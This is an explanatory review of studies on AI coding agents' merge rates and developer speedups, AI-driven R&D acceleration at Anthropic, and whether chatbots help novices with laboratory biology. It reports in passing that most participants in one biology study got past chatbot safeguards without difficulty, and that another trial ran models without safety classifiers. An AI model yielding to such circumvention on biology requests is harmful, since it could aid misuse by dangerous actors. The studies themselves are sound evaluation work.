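METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt at each issue and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback. METR used a single scaffold and put little effort into elicitation, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence of the size of the gap for current models.

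Merge rates are much higher in everyday use. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that maintainers merge 84.3% of pull requests from Claude and 73.5% of those from Codex. Those figures don't contradict METR's, because METR measured what agents produced alone on a fixed list of issues. In everyday use, developers choose which jobs to give an agent, can ask for revisions, and can discard bad results before submitting them.

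A maintainer's approval does not prove that code is good either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the agent pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the rest. If maintainers miss more faults in AI code than in human code, correcting against a human baseline will make the AI code look better than it is.

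### Valid changes that fail the tests

A model can also write a good change and fail the tests. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because this was common in the original SWE-bench. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each task, and dropped the 68% in which at least one of them found a serious fault. In one of the dropped tasks, the code had to issue a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

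Many faults survived the screening, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests fails any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

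The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked out because models often failed them. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks that o3 solved reliably. For a sizeable minority of tasks, then, a change can be correct without passing the tests, contrary to the common view, stated in *SWE-ABS* (2026), that passing is necessary but not sufficient.

This matters for METR's gap, which rests on the assumption that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. METR checked the assumption on 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where a valid change had failed. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI asked whether a valid solution could fail the tests, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the change that a model had actually written. Even when a task's tests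 are unfair, the model's change may still be wrong. METR also covered only three of the 12 projects.

METR's check was small, though, and its 31 changes were not a random sample. Even if they had been, a result of one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Allowing for valid changes that fail would narrow the 24-point gap by about 2 points at the observed rate of 3.7%, but would cut it roughly in half, to 12 points, at 19%.

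OpenAI also found that memorization inflates scores. The issues and their fixes have been public for years, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting's name from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

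Adding more tests catches more faulty code but can also reject acceptable code. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for changes that had passed all the existing ones, looking for any difference in behaviour from the developer's fix. The new tests rejected 26.8% of the changes. Some of those may have been reasonable alternatives, because an issue does not always specify how the code should behave. In one task from METR's 2025 study, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the developer's returned nothing. METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which was right, but a test for that difference would have failed the agent's code.

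Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete change passes. Thin tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to OpenAI's automated review.

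### Results for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with models from 2026. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks that score code against maintainers' standards. One is FrontierCode, which Lu and colleagues developed at Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the criteria for tasks from their own projects, and marked a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

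Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Each model's share of changes that cleared every blocker must be at least as high as its score, since no change can score more than 100%. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks and fewer blockers, the two models scored 54.6% and 53.3%. Among the eight models ranked, SWE-2 fell from third on that version to sixth on the stricter one.

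In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks from 87 projects, also with partial credit and blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Pigott tried to keep the grader from rejecting good solutions or accepting bad ones. Each task's reference solution has to score 100% and the untouched code zero. Nearly half the tasks also have trial solutions, some valid and some lazy or deliberately deceptive, which the grader has to classify correctly.

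Comparing these scores with METR's can't show whether the gap has closed. Both benchmarks use much harder tasks. The median reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471 lines, while the human changes in METR's sample averaged about 17. Neither set of results includes a baseline like METR's 68%, which came from ordinary human changes that projects had already merged. Such a baseline might well be below 100% on FrontierCode 2.0, because in 80% of its tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted.

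## Whether AI makes programmers faster

Code that a maintainer would reject can still save a programmer time if fixing it is quicker than writing it from scratch. It can also slow them down, because they have to write the prompt, wait for the answer, read it and repair it. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, the developers did not notice which of the two was happening.

### The early-2025 trial

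Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool available at the time, February to June 2025, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

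Earlier field studies mostly counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. But AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. The time someone takes to finish a task they defined beforehand is harder to distort in this way.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Their logged times were 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicting a 38% cut.

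The coarse test here is a single question about AI's overall effect, and the detailed one is a log of the time spent on each task. Both came from the developers, so the logs could have been wrong too. Becker and colleagues checked the logs against screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs 24%. The developers misjudged the difference AI made, though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

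The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. Before the adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but the developers had expected those tasks to take slightly longer even without AI. The adjusted confidence interval only just excludes zero, and a method that also accounted for which developers happened to be in the sample gave a somewhat wider interval. The trial is better evidence that the developers overestimated AI's help than that AI slowed them down, because a 20% cut in time is far outside the interval, while no effect is close to its edge.

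### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and judged five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. To make many of these judgments, they split 246 tasks into small groups, and they warn against relying on any single comparison.

The developers' expertise probably left AI with little to add. They lost more time on tasks that were familiar or that they could do from memory. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours on a feature of the version-control system Git that he had never used before. The projects were also large and old, and relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Another developer explained that the AI did not know a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility.

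The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. On tasks that allowed AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 15 minutes, which doesn't account for all 19 extra minutes even if AI saved no time writing code. Writing prompts also took time, and the recordings showed more idle time when AI was allowed.

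None of this explains why the developers kept using AI when they were free to stop. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as a separate likely cause, because people kept using a tool that delayed them when they thought it was helping. Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. A few said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers continued using Cursor after the study. Work that feels easier might also feel faster, but the trial did not test that. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison reports that Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said the study does not fully explain why the developers' beliefs differed from the measurements.

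Lack of practice may also explain the result, but the evidence is unsettled. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the only one initially known to have more experience than that was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later corrected an earlier answer and reported over 100 hours of previous use, and the speedup for the two together was roughly zero.

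Developers may also have done more than each task required. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, though chance could explain the difference. But developers who said their AI tasks had grown in scope slowed down less than the rest, which is the opposite of what would happen if extra work caused the slowdown.

Several simpler explanations for the slowdown fit the evidence poorly. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown. The recordings showed forbidden AI use on only 3 of 54 tasks. Developers who finished every task they had committed to had a 21% slowdown, so unfinished tasks did not cause it either. The tools were mostly the best then available. Becker and colleagues still expected that AI could save time in new or unfamiliar projects,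 and that better models might do so even in the projects studied.

### Why the repeat is harder to trust

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

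Neither estimate rules out zero effect, but the change since the first trial is somewhat clearer. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers, a 31% fall in the ratio. If these two ratios were independent, chance would produce a change at least that large only about 2% of the time, even though their intervals overlap. They are not quite independent, because the returning developers contributed to both. The first ratio also includes six developers who did not return.

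Selection bias is a bigger problem than chance error. More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept this restriction.

The coin flip cannot correct for this, because it only makes the tasks that developers submit comparable with each other. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no effect. The bias also depends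 on how the analysis weights the tasks. The first trial's formula averaged proportional changes, so it would have given a cut of 21% for all ten tasks.

The problems that METR describes do not all push the same way:

| Problem | Likely error in the estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refuse to join | Too low for developers in general |
| Developers withhold tasks where they expect AI to help most | Too low |
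| Pay falls by two thirds | Too low, if it makes more people refuse or withhold tasks |
| Developers leave some no-AI tasks unfinished | Too low, if the unfinished tasks are the slow ones |
| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Too low if they log the whole wait, too high if they forget time spent supervising |
| The quality of the finished work differs | Too low if AI work has better tests and documentation, too high if its code is worse |
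| Developers pick tasks that suit AI | Too high as a measure of added value |

METR considers refusals and withheld tasks the most serious of these, so it thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. After talking to participants, it also believes that AI was saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much more. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the heaviest AI users, who may be of most interest.

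The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. Nobody who declined to join gave the ban on AI as a reason, but one participant said afterwards that the ban would probably keep them from joining another study.

Each remedy METR is considering has a drawback. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might keep more developers in the study, but would cost more. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but would make the study less realistic because they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

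### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Another approach is to let people work as they like and estimate afterwards how long the same work would have taken by hand. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. One language model summarised the sessions, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR measured actual working time by counting the ten-minute periods in which people typed at least one message. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the actual working time, depending on the person.

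The model guesses how long the work would have taken by hand. METR compared 34 of these guesses with human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three. An error of a factor of two could make a true threefold saving appear as anything from 1.5-fold to sixfold. In most of the 34 cases, the model guessed a longer time than the human did. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days, and every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts, even though self-reports had been too high in the first trial.

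METR calls the result a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff had become. The method does capture work with several agents at once, which the trials handled badly. The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people, this is weak evidence that running more agents saves more time, and some of the extra jobs may not have been worth much.

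Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used three language models to estimate how long each merged change by 41 core contributors would have taken by hand. By their estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes that would have needed at least 24 hours of unaided work. A year earlier the share was 2%, but that was only two days out of 101. Nobody can do that much work unaided in a day, so either AI helped or the estimates are too long. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper bound.

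### A fourfold speedup on half the job

Time savings estimated from transcripts apply only to the work people did with AI. To find the gain across a whole job, you also need to know what share of the job that work made up, and "half the job" can mean two different things.

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. By hand, the coding would have taken 16 hours, so the whole day's work would have taken 20. The overall speedup is 20/8, or 2.5 times.

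Now suppose that before AI, the researcher spent four hours coding and four in meetings. With AI, the same coding takes one hour, so the same day's work takes five hours instead of eight. The gain is 8/5, or 1.6 times.

More generally, let *k* be the speedup on tasks done with AI. If those tasks take up a share *a* of people's current working time, the overall gain is 1 − *a* + *ak*. If they made up a share *w* of the original workload, it is 1/(1 − *w* + *w*/*k*). When the share is half, the first formula grows without limit as *k* increases, while the second stays below 2 because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

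The two answers differ because the researcher's work has changed. In the first case, the day's work would have taken 20 hours by hand, and coding accounts for 16 of them, or 80%. In the second, coding accounts for half. People tend to do more of the tasks that AI has sped up, which METR (2026) calls task substitution.

METR distinguishes the time AI saves on old tasks, which people would have done without it, from the time it saves on new tasks, which they choose once they have it. The increase in the value of their work should normally lie between the two. The saving on old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The saving on new tasks overstates the increase because it counts the full time those tasks would have taken by hand, including tasks people would never have done that way.

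Where value falls between them depends on how useful the extra output is. METR's example is an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, and whose output is worth √(documents × pull requests). If each takes an hour by hand, the engineer produces four of each, worth 4. If AI makes pull requests four times as fast, the engineer can write 16 of them in the same four hours. The day's output is then worth √(4 × 16), or 8, so its value has doubled. Other speedups give:

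| Speedup on pull requests | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |

The gap between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new tasks widens as AI gets faster, so it matters more which one a study measured. A manager who wants to know how quickly a team could now repeat last year's work needs the gain on old tasks. Estimates from transcripts are closer to the gain on new tasks, and they leave out the work people did without AI.

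METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. It asked one staff member about eight pull requests, and this person would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for roughly 47% of the time that all eight were estimated to take by hand. If that work had no value, a fourfold time saving across the eight would shrink to about 2.1-fold. The work probably had some value, so the true figure would be between the two.

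The ordering in the table assumes that people know where AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly. The developers in the first trial did not know, and people who switch to tasks where AI slows them down could gain less from AI on their new tasks than on their old ones. The trials fit neither definition exactly, because developers chose their tasks knowing they might or might not have AI.

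Counts of output can mislead, because a large increase in code may lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that worked alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the difference to stages of the work that still depended on people. The increase in releases matters most to someone who needs finished software, although releases vary in size.

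### Asking workers what AI is worth

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about value as well as speed, because people who have switched to low-value work may be much faster without being much more useful. The median reported speedup was 3x, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x.

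The lower figures for value are what we would expect from task substitution, but they also depend on how the questions were worded. METR designed two of the value questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but they did not.

The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in the first trial, working at about the same time, believed AI had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25 times. Based on their logs, they worked at only 0.84 times their speed without AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the error in the trial can't be used to correct the survey. But the trial does show that people can sincerely report a gain of this size when they have none.

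METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of the seven had public output, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains.

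Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey. If people keen on AI were more likely to respond, selection raised the survey's estimates. Selection probably lowered the estimates in the second trial.

The survey covers people's whole jobs, including the parts they do without AI, and its questions are closer to what an employer cares about. The transcripts record what people actually did with AI but leave out the rest of their work. Both methods rely on a guess about how the work would have gone without AI. Workers make that guess in the survey, and a language model makes it from the transcripts. Both guesses tend to favour AI, so agreement between the two methods would be weak confirmation.

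### METR's latest results

METR does not appear to have published a newer randomized trial of developers. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, instead lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling. METR's latest result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is from November and concerns the pace of a whole company. It is based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff.

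The blogger Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

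Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

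Even if the polls were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run. If staff work used to take half the time needed for each advance, and AI made that work 12 times as fast, the company would advance 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8 times, as fast. Half is an illustrative figure, as nobody has measured the real share.

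Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to estimate the effect of the eightfold increase on researchers' total output. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

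The estimate for the company compares Anthropic's progress only with its own earlier progress, not with that of a group working without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. The measured improvement may be too large because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine the full case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

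## Whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology

A beginner in a biology laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and still not know whether a chatbot's advice was to blame, whereas a programmer can run an AI's code and often learn within minutes whether it works. Governments and AI companies study how much chatbots help such beginners mainly because some skills used in medical research could also help someone make a dangerous virus. In the two biology studies from February 2026, mid-2025 chatbots greatly helped beginners with computer-based problems but did not clearly help them in the laboratory.

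### The computer-based study

Zhang and colleagues gave problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions from six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between using chatbots and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one coding task each, and the researchers assigned them to one of the two conditions. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

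Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline result is that people with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the paper labels that interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio too, given the percentages. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to 18% accuracy, or 3.6 times the original 5%. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached 21%.

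The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when right answers are rare, but the gap grows as right answers become more common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 50% to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. From a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval for the odds ratio means accuracy between 2.4 and 5.3 times as high. The benefit is large on either measure, but "about three and a half times as accurate" describes it better than "over four times".

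Beginners with chatbots also did better when partial credit was given, coming closer to the full set of right answers on three benchmarks where they had to select every correct statement. On a virology test, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for beginners with only the internet and 22% for experts without chatbots. The comparison with experts is uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had up to 90.

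The exception was a long virology design task, on which people without chatbots scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues think the chatbots added little because both groups received the key scientific paper and didn't have to find it. The instructions also accidentally left out part of the task, and the researchers graded that part on seven criteria instead of ten. Because the omission affected both groups, it is a bigger problem for comparing people to models than for comparing the two groups.

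On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% working alone, while beginners with chatbots scored 25%. But the beginners with chatbots did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model. A few participants had found some of those questions online, so the result is weak evidence that people improved on the models' answers.

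### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots. Participants worked alone with low-risk materials, were given goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used chatbots.

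There were five tasks. The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core ones, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
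| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The ratio of 0.79 comes from 4 successes among 77 people with chatbots and 5 among 76 without. If random assignment had put one of those five in the chatbot group, and that person had still succeeded, the counts would have been 5 of 78 with chatbots and 4 of 75 without, a ratio of 1.20. Moving one person would therefore have changed the apparent effect of chatbots from harm to help. One additional success in the original chatbot group would have left the ratio just below 1, at 0.99.

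The internet group did better on the main outcome even though the chatbot group did better on most tasks, and the individual task results show how this could happen. People had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task, so anyone who passed both the virus and DNA tasks had completed the core tasks. In the chatbot group, 14 people passed the virus task and 12 passed the DNA task, but only 4 passed both. In the internet group, 9 passed the virus task and 14 passed the DNA task, with 5 passing both. Counts as small as 4 and 5 can easily change by one or two people by chance.

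The trial had low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues chose its size by assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group would finish, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with the same kind of test would need roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

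The trial still provides evidence against large absolute gains. It was designed to detect a rise in success from 19% to 40%, a gain of 21 percentage points. The interval for the difference between the groups excludes a gain that large, running from 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the chatbot group. But the same rise is a 2.1-fold increase, which the interval for the ratio does not exclude because it reaches 2.62. Chatbots could therefore have doubled a beginner's chance of success, though that chance would still have been small.

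### Finer results from the same trial

A yes or no on the whole core sequence discards most of what happened in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues also examined individual tasks, speed and partial progress, but they had not planned all of these analyses in advance:

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Planned as the main outcome | 5.2% with chatbots, 6.6% without |
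| Completing single tasks | Planned as secondary outcomes | Higher with chatbots on three of the four tasks after the warm-up |
| Time to success | Planned as exploratory | About six days sooner for growing cells, no clear difference for the core sequence |
| Reaching a milestone within each task | Planned | Higher with chatbots on three of four tasks, none statistically significant |
| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Exploratory, and not among the listed planned outcomes | Higher with chatbots at 21 steps |
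| Pooled estimate for a typical task | Made afterwards | 1.42 times the success rate, interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Planning the analysis in advance matters because researchers who choose one after seeing the results can unintentionally favour the one that shows an effect. Hong and colleagues did make some changes to their plan. For instance, they lowered the standard for success on the virus task after the trial had ended, but they did so before learning who had used chatbots, so they could not have deliberately favoured either group.

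The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among everyone in the trial, the success rate was 1.25 times as high with chatbots (interval 0.97 to 1.62). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was 80% with chatbots and 63% without, which met the trial's threshold for significance. That threshold was fairly easy to meet because the test was only for improvement and wasn't corrected for the number of tasks. If chatbots had no effect on any of four independent tasks, testing each at the 5% level would still produce at least one false improvement about 19% of the time. The earlier success in growing cells also suggests a benefit, but it comes from the same people doing the same task.

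Higher completion at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. The steps are not independent, since the same people attempted all the tasks, and anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Seven of the steps counted as complete once someone had started a task or ordered materials, even the wrong ones. A statistical model of how far people got in each task put the probability of a positive effect between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. At the lower end, there is about a one in five chance that chatbots made no difference or slowed progress.

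Getting further also did not reliably lead to finishing the task. The internet group did better only at the last step of assembling DNA. Twenty-two people with chatbots and 18 without reached that point, but 12 of the 22 completed the task, compared with 14 of the 18. Those numbers are too small to show that chatbots hurt people at the end, but they illustrate why a count of steps cannot replace the final outcome as a measure of who can finish.

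The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. When Hong and colleagues used this model to estimate success on the core sequence, the ratio was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The model's ratio was above 1 because people with chatbots had done better on most of the individual tasks. It is probably a better guide to the average effect than the raw count of four successes against five, but the researchers chose the model after the trial. A small benefit is more likely than harm, though the data don't rule out either.

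### Whether the two studies really disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. With chatbots, accuracy on the computer-based problems was about 3.6 times as high as without them, while the success rate in the laboratory was 0.79 times as high. If both intervals are accurate and the true ratios were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. Using the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 gives a similar figure because, although that estimate is closer to 3.6, it is also more precise.

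*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets the two results as a sign that chatbots may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is a reasonable reading, but the studies also differ in other ways. The computer-based study gave people well-defined, expert-written questions, and about 80% of those with chatbots directly asked a model for an answer at some point. In the laboratory, people had to work out what to ask and then carry out the answer, whereas a benchmark question requires only a correct answer.

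The users also differed. Some people in the computer-based study had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, which may have helped them get better answers. Only ten people answered the questions on six of its eight benchmarks, so its average may not apply to beginners in general. The laboratory trial had more participants but far fewer outcomes.

Safety restrictions probably don't explain the gap. The models in the laboratory trial ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. In the computer-based study, about 90% of the people with chatbots reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

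### Why chatbots helped less in the laboratory

The most common explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and that is hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner may still not recognise them. Hong and colleagues found that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which fits the idea that people needed demonstrations more than text.

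A lack of manual skill explains the results for individual tasks less well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and judgement by eye, but beginners did it better than the researchers had expected, even without chatbots. It was also the task where chatbots helped most clearly. Chatbots did not raise the success rate at assembling DNA, which required people to analyse sequences and choose the right materials before they did any work by hand. If manual skill were the whole problem, chatbots should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

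Wrong advice better explains the results of the DNA task. Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

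In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' conversations with the chatbots. They found that the advice was frequently incorrect and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. These errors do not show how many people would have succeeded with better advice, because someone with the right materials can still make a mistake at the bench. But they weaken the argument that better chatbots could never help beginners much with physical work.

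Poor elicitation may have contributed. Some participants hardly used the chatbots, and about 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The true percentage may be lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better alone than with beginners, which also suggests that people often fail to draw on everything the models can do.

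However, people who used the chatbots more in the laboratory did not clearly do better at growing cells. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from heavier use. People also chose how much to use the chatbots, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. To find out whether the problem was how people used the chatbots, researchers would have to randomly assign some of them to better training.

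Advice on using chatbots can also depend on the task. In the computer-based study, beginners who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, because the models usually gave better answers than the beginners could on their own. On a task where the models are often wrong, deferring to them could waste days of work.

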